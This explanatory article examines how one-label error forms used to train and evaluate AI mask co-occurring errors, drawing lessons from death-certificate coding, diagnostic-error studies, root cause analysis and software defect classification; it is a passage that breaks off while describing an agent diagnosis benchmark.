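# Forced single-cause attribution in the error labels used to train and evaluate AI

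## How an error label becomes a training signal

Forced single-cause attribution is a rule in an error-labelling scheme that requires reviewers to name one category, step or agent as the cause of a failure, even when several apply. Companies and researchers who review AI output use such rules in feedback menus, benchmarks and training data. Developers count the resulting labels to decide what to repair and also train models on them, so the layout of a form can affect how a model behaves several stages later.

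An annotator is the person or AI model that assigns the labels. Many research teams now use language models as annotators to save money, but *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested models of that time, such as GPT-4o, and concluded that they could not yet be fully trusted. A language model that annotates another model's outputs is called an LLM judge.

Annotators choose from an error taxonomy, a fixed list of defined error categories. The taxonomy in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), for example, has ten types of error in machine-written text, grouped into language errors, factual errors and "reader issues", meaning passages a reader could not follow without outside help. Its designers refined the list over several pilot studies, in which 30 crowd workers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs.

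### One answer with three errors

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened and asks for a source. The chatbot answers 1859, the year digging began, instead of 1869. It names no source, and half of the reply is in a table whose columns have collapsed. The reply therefore has a wrong fact, a missed instruction and bad formatting.

The response format determines whether the annotator can record one label, all that apply, a yes or no for each label, or a ranking. All three labels are reasonable here, and together they form the annotator's response set, which is every label the annotator would accept before having to choose. A one-label form records only one of them, probably the wrong fact. Some forms use a priority rule, an order that determines which error is recorded when several are present. Without a written rule, annotators tend to develop one by habit. Either way, the missing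 source and the broken table are masked, meaning that they are in the answer but not in the record.

The stored label can be very short. In *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), which uses AI annotators to find translation errors, the model returns an exact copy of the faulty text, a category, and a severity of minor, major or critical. In that format, the label for the Suez answer would be "1859", "factual error", "major". The format allows multiple entries, but under a one-label rule this would be the only one.

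Translation researchers have a standard way to turn such entries into a score, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark up to five errors in each segment of text and give each error a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 penalty points, a minor one 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the power to tell them apart. If the Suez answer has two major errors and a minor one, it gets 11 points when every error is recorded, but only 5 when the wrong fact is the only one recorded.

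MQM annotators can record several errors per segment, but the scheme still forces a choice when errors occur in the same stretch of text. Under the guidelines in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), the annotator need mark only the most severe one. If errors tie in severity, the annotator picks the first matching category on a list that puts accuracy before fluency and fluency before terminology. *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translations into Sinitic languages, has a similar rule that keeps the leftmost span of the highest severity. The GPT-3 taxonomy avoids the problem by letting spans overlap. Each span gets exactly one type, but an annotator can highlight the same words twice.

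### From the stored label to the trained model

Preference comparisons, a common kind of feedback, contain no error labels. The annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. In the usual set-up, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = r(A) − r(B) is the gap between their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices.

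The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. More simply, developers can train the chatbot on the highest-scoring of several answers.

Unlike comparisons, error labels give reasons for a judgment. A reward model can also learn from these labels, by predicting either a score, such as the MQM total, or the errors themselves. Masking begins to matter at this stage. Assume-negative training treats every label the annotator did not choose as absent, so the Suez record becomes evidence that an answer with no source and a broken table followed its instructions and had good formatting. Records of answers whose only fault is a broken table will counteract this, and the remaining damage depends on how often errors occur together.

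A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than only the finished answer. This helps with long tasks, where a single verdict at the end gives little guidance about what went wrong. The labels used to train such a model often follow a first-error rule, which means the annotator labels the solution only up to its first wrong step.

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's translation team used human error labels to train a public model. The team first trained a copy of Gemma 3, a general language model, to mark error spans in new translations, using MQM ratings from the WMT translation competitions of 2020 to 2023. It converted these marks into rewards for particular tokens (words or pieces of words) using the standard MQM weights. The training algorithm then added these to rewards for the translation as a whole. Training also used four other reward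 models.

On the largest model, the average error score on MetricX, an automatic quality measure, fell from 4.04 to 3.09. The rise from 83.1 to 84.4 on COMET22 is better evidence of real improvement, because a version of MetricX had also served as a reward and COMET22 had not. Neither number isolates the effect of the error labels, because the team had also trained the model on example translations. The human evaluation shows more clearly why categories are useful. Translation from Japanese into English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4 penalty points. The categories, unlike the total, showed that the decline came from mistranslated names, while the other kinds of error became less serious or less common.

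### Three forms of forcing, and two problems that resemble it

The Suez form allows only one category. The other two kinds of forcing, to one step and to one responsible agent, arise mostly with AI agents. These are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

When a form allows only one step, the annotator must choose the decisive error, the step responsible for the failure, though datasets define it differently. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. The paper gives that step exactly one category, even though 68% of the runs it studied from one system, Magentic-One, contained at least two failures. When several agents share a task, the annotator may also have to name the one responsible, as in the Who&When dataset. If one agent passes on a wrong file name and another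 opens the file without checking, an annotator who can name only one agent must leave out a contributing factor, a condition that helped to produce the failure without being its only cause.

Badly defined categories are a separate problem. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) checked an automated failure analyser against 40 hand-labelled runs of web agents. It matched the human label in all ten cases where the agent was stuck in a loop, but in only eight of the ten where the agent had made no reasonable attempt. The researchers attribute the misses to an unclear distinction between a very short attempt and none. Allowing more than one label per run would not make that distinction clearer. A list of categories can also mix the kind of mistake with its impact. *AgentAtlas* (2026) splits the single AGENTRX label into these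 two parts, since the same mistake can be harmless in one setting and leak private data in another.

Annotators also choose labels that would be wrong whatever the form allowed. Among the frequent error types in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026), AI annotators most often miscategorized style and fluency errors. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much of the labelling error comes from the model by giving people the same test. Errors that people share with the model are attributed to the difficulty of the task, and the rest are attributed to the model. However, this calculation needs one true label per item. If the key for the Suez answer gives "factual error", a model that answers "formatting" is marked wrong even though that label is also correct.

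All of these problems can make annotators disagree. In *Real-World Summarization*, two sets of human annotations had an overlap score of 0.34 on where the errors were (measured by F1, where 1 is a perfect match), and 0.20 when the error type also had to match. Vague categories, slips and forced choices could each explain part of the drop, but their effects can't be separated using the scores alone.

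### Why designers ask for one label

The obvious reason to ask for only one cause is speed. Barke and colleagues had annotators mark every failure in a run before picking the critical one, which took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, or 62.5 hours for 170 runs. Asking for one cause could let annotators skip most of that marking, although an annotator who wants to choose well still has to look for other possible causes.

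Single labels also make counting easy. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in many languages, gives each failed run one of five failure modes, so the shares add up to 100%. For the small model EuroLLM-9B, 43% of failures came from hitting the step limit. *UniACE* (2026) allows several categories per run and reports each category as a share of all labels, so a reader cannot tell how many runs had a given problem. Dividing by the number of failed runs instead would show this, but the percentages would add up to more than 100%.

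Designers also hope that a single label will raise agreement between annotators, which they measure with a coefficient such as kappa. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Barke and colleagues reached a mean kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs, with one label at the critical step and a checklist for doubtful cases. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), human and AI annotators who had to classify by the primary failure, "not secondary symptoms", reached at least 0.57. These figures show that annotators can apply a common rule. They are not evidence that the items contained no other errors, and without a multi-label run on the same items, they cannot show that the single label raised agreement.

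The best argument for using a single label is that it gives engineers a target. The analyser built by Wang and colleagues sorts failed runs into four exclusive categories in order of priority. Agents stuck midway made up 42% to 49% of failures, the largest group for every model tested, and the team responded with a system of intermediate milestones. Training with milestone rewards raised the success rate of one model, Gemma3-12B, from 6.4% to 43.0%. Because the analyser checks for a wrong final answer before it checks for loops, it counts an agent that looped and then gave a wrong answer only under the wrong answer. The true share of runs with loops can therefore only be higher than the reported share, so the case for milestones still holds.

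### Where single labels are in use

Besides influencing reward models, single labels can affect which data is used for training. *AgentHER* (2026) describes a pipeline that relabels failed agent runs for reuse, and its first stage gives each run one failure type. In the version that uses keyword rules, a run labeled "tool error" can never count as recoverable. If a run has both a tool error and a wrong result, which label it gets can therefore change how the pipeline treats the whole run.

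Researchers also label the mistakes that judges make. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested five judging methods on 931 runs of phone-operating agents. When at least four methods contradicted the human verdict, the researchers assigned the case to one of seven root causes. If a judge misread a screenshot and also misunderstood the task, the tally would include only one of those faults.

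Failure reports, which tell a development team what to fix, don't technically require a single label per failure. The LLM judge in *CocoaBench* (2026) is told to list every category that fits a failed run, even partially. This costs almost nothing extra per run, but the risk shifts from missing labels to spurious ones.

Ordinary users face the same choice when they click a thumbs-down button. The large AI companies don't say clearly how many reasons they accept. In Gemini, a user who marks a response as bad can "select a reason", according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. For AI features in Google Docs, Google asks for "the issue you found". OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to report a conversation by tapping the thumbs-down and then "Select an issue". The singular wording suggests one reason, but neither company states a limit. Microsoft tells users of Copilot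 in its office programs that a pane will prompt them to say what went wrong, but doesn't say how many reasons they can give. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* describes the thumbs buttons but doesn't mention a list of reasons. A third-party tutorial, Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, describes a dropdown for the issue type, and dropdowns normally accept one answer.

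Smaller companies are more explicit about how many reasons a user can choose. MobileAction's *Give feedback on responses* has a "single select" menu with options including "Incorrect or incomplete", "Not what I asked for" and "Style or tone". At least two of these could reasonably apply to the Suez answer. OpenRouter's *Report Feedback* asks for the category that "best describes the issue", whereas Sophos' *Give feedback* lets users attach several tags to one submission. Amazon's design guidelines for such dialogues, Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, offer checkboxes for choosing several reasons or a radio group for choosing one.

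How companies then use the chosen reason is less clear. Google has trained staff review Gemini feedback and uses the data to develop its "machine-learning technologies", which could include reward models, though the phrase doesn't name them. Microsoft uses Copilot feedback to resolve issues and rank feature requests, so a masked complaint could at least lower a problem's priority. Many of the menus also have a text box where users can describe errors they couldn't select, but a person or model has to sort that text into categories before anyone can count the errors.

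## What medicine learned from recording one cause

Doctors often list several diseases on a death certificate, but standard mortality tables count each death under only one. The World Health Organization sets the rules for choosing it, so that countries can compare their figures. These amount to a long, detailed priority rule, but unlike the one-label feedback menus of AI companies, they apply to a full list of conditions, which stays in the record.

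### From a death certificate to one underlying cause

WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, the manual for the current international classification of diseases, defines the underlying cause of death as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death". For accidents and violence, it is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. The guide focuses on the start of the chain of events because public health measures prevent deaths by breaking such chains.

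The death certificate has two parts. The doctor writes the condition that led directly to death on the top line of Part 1, and writes the cause of each condition on the line below it. Part 2 is for other significant conditions that contributed to the death. Coders then give every condition a code and work through a series of steps to select one.

During the pandemic, WHO published a sample death certificate in *Medical certification, ICD mortality coding, and reporting mortality associated with COVID-19*. Part 1 lists acute respiratory distress syndrome, due to pneumonia, due to COVID-19. Suppose the doctor also entered diabetes in Part 2. The coder first checks whether the condition on the lowest line, COVID-19, could have caused everything above it. It could, so it becomes the provisional starting point. The coder then checks whether another condition on the certificate obviously caused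 COVID-19, and whether COVID-19 is too vague to be useful or unlikely to cause death. None of these applies. Finally, the coder looks for special instructions that would replace the starting point with another code, and COVID-19 remains the underlying cause.

A single-cause table counts this death only under COVID-19, while a multiple-cause table counts it once under each of the four conditions.

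On less straightforward certificates, the result can depend on the order in which the doctor listed the conditions. In one of WHO's examples, the first line gives pneumonia as the direct cause of death, the second lists a hip fracture and heart failure, and the third lists tripping on a carpet and coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries). Coders read from left to right and follow the first causal chain they find, so the starting point is tripping on the carpet. If the doctor lists the same conditions but puts heart failure before the hip fracture and atherosclerosis before the accident, the starting point is atherosclerosis.

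The special instructions can also lead the coder to record a cause other than the one that started the chain. If a certificate lists a heart attack due to coronary atherosclerosis due to generalised atherosclerosis, the coder first selects the generalised disease but then records the heart attack. WHO acknowledges that some instructions may look wrong to a doctor, but asks countries not to correct them on their own because that would make their data less comparable with other countries' data.

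### What the single-cause table leaves out

WHO wants countries to record multiple causes as well as the underlying one. With multiple-cause data, researchers can study avoidable complications and the effect of diseases that occur together. Coders also need the full list to correctly apply the rules for selecting the underlying cause.

*Diabetes reporting as a cause of death* followed 11,927 Americans with diabetes, 540 of whom died. Diabetes appeared on 39% of their death certificates but was the underlying cause in only 10% of the deaths. A table that lists only the underlying cause would therefore omit diabetes from about three-quarters of the deaths in which a doctor had mentioned it.

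This fraction also varies between groups. According to *Factors associated with reporting multiple causes of death*, when diabetes was on the certificate, it was the underlying cause for 52% of people who died before 45, but for only 28% of those who died between 65 and 84. Older people tend to have more diseases that could be recorded as the underlying cause, which probably explains much of the difference. Anyone who used the single-cause table to compare age groups would underestimate the role of diabetes most among older people.

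A form that accepts several answers doesn't solve the whole problem, though, because it records only what the person filling it in notices and writes down. Diabetes was missing from 61% of the certificates in the study of 540 deaths. Some of those patients may have died of something unrelated, but in other cases the doctor may have left out a disease that mattered.

### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

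The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's 1976 paper *Causes* set out a model that helps show what a single-cause table omits. In this model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together make a disease inevitable, and each condition in the set is a component cause. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and a component that belongs to all of them is a necessary cause. Epidemiologists often draw each sufficient cause as a pie with the components as slices. The disease occurs once a pie is complete, so removing any slice prevents the cases that pie would have produced.

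Phenylketonuria is a real example with two factors. People with this inherited disorder can't properly break down phenylalanine, which is present in most protein, and without treatment the build-up damages the brain. The damage requires both the genetic defect and a diet containing phenylalanine. Removing either one would prevent practically all cases, so 100% of cases are attributable to the gene and 100% to the diet, and the two shares add up to 200%.

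Most diseases have a mixture of joint and separate causes. Suppose that 100 workers develop a lung disease. In 40 of them, smoking and dust at work were both necessary for the disease. In another 30, only smoking was necessary, and in 20, only the dust was. The last 10 became ill for other reasons. Without smoking, there would have been 70 fewer cases, and without dust, 60 fewer. The attributable shares are therefore 70% and 60%. They add up to 130%, although removing both factors would prevent only 90 cases, because the sum counts the 40 joint cases twice.

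Dividing the sum of the counts by the number of cases gives the average number of listed causes per case, which is 1.3 here. A single-cause table counts each of the 40 joint cases under only one of its causes, so the figure for smoking could be anything from 30 to 70, depending on the priority rule. The total would be 100% each time, and the table wouldn't show that 40 cases had two causes.

Andrew Stokes and Samuel Preston estimated the share of US deaths due to diabetes by following participants in two national datasets rather than relying on death certificates. They put the share as high as 12%, according to *Deaths From Diabetes May Be Three Times Higher Than Thought, Study Finds* (Caffrey, 2017). Boston University, where Stokes works, gives the share as 3.3% to 3.7% when counting only the underlying causes on death certificates. By the researchers' estimate, diabetes was the third leading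 cause of death in 2010, but it ranked seventh officially at the time of the study.

An attributable share estimates how many deaths would not have happened without diabetes. It is a different quantity from the single-cause count, not a corrected version of it. The estimate could be too high if people with diabetes differ from others in ways the analysis missed. The ranking also needs care because it compares an attributable share for diabetes with single-cause counts for other diseases, whose figures might also rise under the new method.

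### Diagnostic errors rarely have one cause

Doctors have also studied the causes of their own mistakes, which are closer to the errors that AI annotators label than the diseases on death certificates are. For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon examined 100 cases of diagnostic error by internists. They found the cases through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, then reviewed the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

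Seven of the 100 cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers found 548 contributing factors, an average of 5.9 per case. Some were problems with the system, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures. Others were cognitive, meaning they lay in the doctor's thinking. The most common was premature closure, in which the doctor stops considering alternatives once a diagnosis seems to fit.

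System factors contributed to 65 cases and cognitive factors to 74. Only 93 cases had at least one of these, so 65 + 74 − 93 = 46 must have had both. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports system factors alone in 19% of cases and cognitive factors alone in 28%, which is consistent with this calculation.

These numbers make it possible to work out what a one-label form would have done to the results:

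| | Every type counted | One label, cognitive first | One label, system first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| System | 65 | 19 | 65 |
| Cognitive | 74 | 74 | 28 |
| Total | 146 | 100 | 100 |

The same 100 cases would make cognitive errors seem almost four times as common as system problems under one priority rule, and system problems more than twice as common as cognitive errors under the other. A hospital might reasonably spend its money on training doctors if it saw the first result and on repairing procedures if it saw the second.

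The figure of 5.9 factors per case is less reliable than the overlap because it depends on how finely the researchers divided the factors and how long they looked for them. The cases also weren't a random sample, and quality reviewers may be more likely to notice complicated failures.

A Swiss study from 2026 avoids this last problem. For *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two clinicians reviewed hospital admissions in random order and found diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 patients. In 40 of the 52, the treating doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. In 31 they had not ordered appropriate tests, and in 30 they had not acted on critical findings from the physical examination. These add up to 101 failures among 52 patients. Since each patient could have at most three, at least 25 must have had two or more. Multiple causes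 are therefore common in ordinary admissions too.

The factors can also be so entangled that picking one makes little sense. *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a patient whom doctors treated for heart failure while she was dying of tuberculosis. No interpreter was present when she arrived, and the team didn't know that she was taking infliximab, a drug that weakens the immune system. A heart scan that would have cast doubt on the diagnosis got lost in a queue. Two junior doctors suspected a lung disease, but their senior colleague dismissed the idea. Mull, Reilly and Myers argue that preventing any one of the system problems would presumably have led to the correct diagnosis sooner.

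When the hospital discussed the case, staff talked about the interpreters, the medication records and the scan but avoided the errors in the doctors' reasoning, even though no form limited them to one category. Mull and colleagues say people are generally reluctant to discuss cognitive errors because these errors feel personal. Annotators who judge a colleague's work, or their own company's model, could develop a similar habit, and a multi-label form would not prevent it.

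### Root cause analysis and its critics

Hospitals investigate serious incidents with a family of methods called root cause analysis, which they adopted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A team reconstructs what happened, looks for the reasons, and writes a plan to keep it from happening again. Software companies hold similar reviews after outages.

Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, first object to the name, which implies that an incident has one root cause, or at most a few. They also criticise techniques such as timelines and the "five whys", in which investigators ask why something happened and then repeatedly ask why of each answer. These techniques favour a single line of events over an account of how several conditions interacted. Investigators work to a deadline, 60 days in the UK and 45 in the US when the paper appeared,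 and may stop at a cause that suits everyone involved. They can easily leave out causes that the hospital can't do anything about, such as the design of a supplier's equipment.

The paper describes a hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigators found that an assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the operating room, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a training programme, better documentation, a poster about double checks and a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens for a different patient.

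This case is weaker evidence against naming a single cause than it first seems, because the investigators had named two. The problem was the response, since none of the measures Peerally and colleagues list would have kept a second lens out of the room. Other research suggests such responses are typical. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites a study by Kellogg and colleagues in which the most common results of root cause analyses were training and reminders of existing policy. A better list of causes would not have helped much if hospitals had still chosen the easiest remedy.

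The objection to naming a single cause is stronger where events are rare and complex. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a 2025 review of investigations in community mental health services, reports that the main criticism of the method is that it oversimplifies causation. According to one study in the review, mental health investigators rarely find root causes, and the method is a poor fit for events such as suicide.

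Defenders of root cause analysis reply that hospitals can repair it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017), a newsletter article responding to Peerally and others, insists that the method "is not dead". The US National Patient Safety Foundation published the most detailed proposal in 2015, calling it RCA2, or "root cause analysis and actions". The guidance accepts that incidents generally have many contributing factors and that the old name is misleading. It ranks remedies by strength and asks for at least one strong or intermediate remedy per investigation, and a way to measure whether each remedy works. Training and new written policies count as weak, so much of the plan from the lens case would have ranked low.

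The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Peerally and colleagues also call root cause analysis promising, and they propose trained investigators, stronger remedies and the joint analysis of many incidents. Joint analysis matters for labelling because a badly designed product might seem a minor factor in any one incident and stand out only when investigators compare many. They could not find that pattern if each report had recorded only the main cause.

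England went further and replaced its national policy. The 2010 Serious Incident Framework had defined incidents needing investigation mainly by their harmful outcomes, as *Closing investigations* explains. Research covered in *Systems Thinking in Mental Health Patient Safety* found that the framework led to poor reports and little learning. The National Health Service introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in August 2022 and made it mandatory from autumn 2023 for NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026) says the aim is to move from blaming individuals to understanding the system in which they work. The new framework also covers near misses, in which nobody was harmed.

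It is still unclear whether recording several causes has made patients safer. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a June 2026 comparison of investigation reports from mental healthcare, cites a recent review that found little research linking systems-based investigations to improvements. The case for recording several causes rests mainly on evidence that incidents have several causes, and there is much less evidence that hospitals prevent more harm once they record them.

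### What carries over to AI labels

The most useful practice to copy from death certificates is that the doctor records all the conditions, and one is chosen later under a published rule. A team labelling AI errors could do the same by asking annotators for every error and using a program to select the main one. If the team's priorities changed, it could apply a new rule to the old records instead of paying annotators to look at the outputs again, as it would have to with a one-label form.

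WHO also recommends keeping the doctor's exact words alongside the code, so that others can check the coding. It forbids software that prompts doctors with lists of diseases, on the grounds that lists limit the range of diagnoses. Feedback menus limit the range of error labels in the same way, although many have text boxes that preserve errors the taxonomy's designers didn't foresee.

The idea of an underlying cause carries over less well. It suits an agent's run, where one mistake can lead to another. When one agent gave the wrong file name and the second didn't check it, both mistakes were components of the same sufficient cause, and correcting either could have saved the task. But in the chatbot's answer about the Suez Canal, the wrong date did not cause the missing source or the broken table, so there is no chain to trace back. If each error is enough to make the answer unacceptable,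 correcting just one would not save it. No single error would then pass the test of what would have happened without it, and the attributable shares would add up to zero. A list of errors describes such an answer better than any account of its cause.

Developers can also repair one step and run the task again, which coroners can't do. Death from one disease rules out a later death from another, a complication that statisticians study as competing risks, but a finished answer can show all its errors at once.

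Medicine and AI differ most in how they use the labels. A mortality table is used to compare populations, so a consistent rule can be more valuable than a medically correct one. If the rule misses the same proportion of diabetes deaths every year, the trend is still right, and analysts who know the proportion can correct the total. The same correction works for counts of AI errors. Suppose 100 chatbot answers have broken tables, but only 30 get the formatting label because the other 70 also have a factual error, which takes priority. A team that knows from an audit that only 30% of broken tables get the label can divide 30 by 0.3 to recover the correct total.

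That correction doesn't identify the 70 answers, and training uses a separate label for each one. Under assume-negative training, all 70 become examples of good formatting. The gaps are also systematic. Because the priority rule always puts factual errors first, the labels penalise broken tables only in accurate answers. The reward model may learn this pattern, which becomes clearer the more consistently annotators apply the rule.

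## What software engineering learned from classifying defects and outages

Unlike coroners, software engineers can test a diagnosis by changing the code and seeing whether the failure stops. This hasn't settled how they should label what went wrong. Researchers at IBM replaced one broad question with several narrower ones. Engineers who review outages have disputed whether a failure has a single cause.

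### One value on each of several attributes

*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes a scheme (ODC) that gives each software defect one value for each of several attributes. The defect type describes the correction the programmer made. The trigger is the condition that allowed the defect to surface, such as a heavy workload or a new hardware platform. Other attributes can cover severity, which IBM rated from 1 to 4, and the effect on customers.

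The 1992 version has eight defect types, and programmers distinguish between something missing and something incorrect:

| Defect type | What the programmer had to correct |
|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, a user or product interface, or a global data structure, with a formal design change |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as a wrong starting value |
| Interface | Communication with other components, modules or device drivers |
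| Checking | Validation of data before the program uses it |
| Timing/serialization | Management of shared or real-time resources |
| Build/package/merge | Mistakes in libraries, change management or version control |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |
| Algorithm | The efficiency or correctness of a task, without a design change |

Suppose the broken table in the Suez answer came from the program that displays the chatbot's replies. The program needs text in every cell, but the answer has no source, so one cell is empty and the columns collapse. A programmer fixes this by adding a check for empty cells. In ODC, the defect type is "checking" (missing), the trigger is a boundary condition, and the effect on the customer is poor usability. Someone who had to name a single cause could blame the missing check, the empty cell or the testers who never tried an empty cell. ODC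 records the missing check and the empty cell separately, and doesn't require anyone to decide which matters more.

Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) records a defect's type separately from its trigger, so the type labels can be mutually exclusive without making labelers choose between a type such as "checking" and a trigger. ODC also classifies defects rather than failures, so a crash caused by two bugs produces two records. Labelers must still choose a single type when a repair changes both a check and an interface.

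Chillarege and colleagues avoid asking programmers at which stage of development a defect arose, because they regard the answer as an opinion. They ask about the correction instead, which the programmer has just made and can describe reliably. Analysts look for causes later, in the distribution of many defects. Function defects, for example, point to the high-level design and should become rare by the final tests. In one IBM component with a troubled history, they rose to almost half of all defects in the last period, which suggested another design review rather than more testing. The researchers chose this component in hindsight, so the example shows what the method could have revealed but is not evidence that it changed a project.

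Data on what triggers defects can correct mistaken beliefs about what to test. Boundary conditions were the most common trigger of a type of memory corruption in the MVS operating system. IBM engineers had thought the main trigger was timing, which accounted for only 12.4% of these defects. Inspecting the code for boundary cases would find more of the defects than testing on many hardware configurations, for the same cost or less.

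Classifying a defect took from under a minute to four minutes, but only because the programmer had already diagnosed and fixed it. People who annotate AI output seldom have a diagnosis or a fix to work from. They could still label the edit an answer needs, such as replacing a date, adding a source or rebuilding a table, without guessing why the model made the mistake. Inferring causes from these edits would be less reliable than in ODC, because correcting an answer doesn't repair the model that wrote it.

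### How well people agree on defect types

Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) only works if different people give the same defect the same type. El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, tested this at a German company where pairs of inspectors read new code and classified the defects they found. Using a modified list of the IBM types, one pair reached an agreement (kappa) of 0.66 and the other 0.82. The first pair had trouble telling "data" from "assignment", and merging the two categories raised its kappa to 0.73.

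The researchers could calculate these figures only from defects that both inspectors found, which were 99 of 432 for the first pair and 41 of 173 for the second. When they simulated the missing classifications under pessimistic assumptions, kappa almost always stayed above 0.6.

Students did much worse in a 2006 study by Falessi and Cantone, *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*. Each of 112 students classified 24 short pieces of code, each with one planted defect. Students who were unsure could choose two defect types or none, but they chose exactly one in 97% of cases and chose two only 17 times in about 2,600 answers. Yet two students had, on average, a 43% chance of classifying the same defect differently.

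Individual students therefore had little trouble choosing one type, but they often chose different ones from each other. Allowing a second label did little to reveal the alternatives. The set-up may have discouraged students from using it, since each piece of code had only one defect and the exercise was part of a course test.

Disagreement was 60% for defects unlike any the students had seen in training, and 17% for defects with at least two similar training examples. The two groups contained different defects, so part of the gap may exist because one group was harder to classify. Even so, a team that gets low agreement should probably try better training examples before it rewrites its taxonomy.

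Recent studies have used AI to do some of the labelling. In *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a company recorded the type of failure separately from its origin. A senior manager reclassified 55 defects without seeing the original labels, and agreement with those labels (kappa) was 0.84 for type and 0.76 for origin. Chillarege and colleagues would expect origin to be less reliable, but with only 55 defects the gap could be due to chance.

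*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a better reason to separate attributes. AI models from four vendors sorted 18 defects into seven categories with a kappa of 0.80, and their disagreements were about which check had found the defect. In ODC, that information is part of the trigger and wouldn't affect the defect type.

Faulty AI answers can be harder to classify than faulty code. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), raters agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct, but much less on whether a wrong answer showed a particular kind of reasoning failure (kappa of 0.05 to 0.35).

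### The five whys and outage reviews

An outage review covers more than the defect, including why nobody caught it earlier. Many software teams, like hospital investigators, use the five whys for this. Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys* traces the technique to Toyota's founder, Sakichi Toyoda, in the 1930s.

In Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), the engineer John Allspaw criticises a Five Whys chain often used as a teaching example. In the example, a server failed because an engineer misused an obscure subsystem. The engineer didn't know how to use it because they hadn't been trained, and the chain ends with a manager who didn't train new engineers thoroughly.

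Each of these answers may be true, but each determines the next question. Asking why the server failed could equally have led to the tests, the code review or time pressure. If every "why" had three true answers, five rounds would allow 3^5 = 243 chains, and the review would follow only one.

The point where an investigation stops is also arbitrary. Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who says investigators may stop at a convenient answer (as in hospitals), at a familiar kind of event, or when they run out of information. He would rather ask engineers how they did their work, for example how they gained confidence in the code before releasing it. Their accounts give a fuller picture but are much harder to count than labels.

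An earlier post, Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), takes its title from a phrase safety researchers use for the contributing causes of an accident, which are like the slices of one of Rothman's pies.

A review form can reflect this by providing one box for the trigger and a separate list for the contributing factors. If a new release crashes a service, the release is the trigger, and the factors might be a missing test, a decision to update every server at once and an alarm that nobody was watching.

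Some failures do have one cause that deserves most of the attention. Bill Wilson, who began working in nuclear power around 1994, commented under the post that his training had taught him to expect two or three root causes, plus contributing factors. In his first big investigation, he found only one. The software vendor's tests focused on unintended changes and largely ignored whether the intended ones worked. This weakness had caused problems several times in the previous couple of years. The vendor had expected him to blame a human error in changing the code.

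Allspaw concedes that a single root cause is easy to explain and document and gives a team one thing to fix, which helps because someone must decide what to repair first. But a team can choose its first repair without claiming to have found the only cause. If every factor was necessary, repairing any of them would have prevented the outage, and the sensible choice depends on how much work each repair takes and how many future outages it would prevent. Past reports help a team estimate the number of outages prevented only if they list all the factors.

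Chillarege and colleagues suggest using ODC labels, which take little effort to assign, to find where defects cluster, and saving detailed root cause analysis for those areas.

### AI agents that look for several faults

Companies are now testing AI agents on this kind of diagnosis. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes 126 tasks in which an agent receives a complaint about a telecom network, queries the devices and reports the root causes. The correct answer is a set of causes, each consisting of a device, the affected part and the fault. The set has one cause in 66 tasks, two in 44, and three or more in 16. To pass, the agent must report every cause in the set and no others.

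Codex with GPT-5.5, the best of the four agents in the main comparison, passed 47.6% of these tasks, while human experts passed 81%. The researchers also give partial scores, calculated as the number of items shared by the agent's set and the correct set, divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined.

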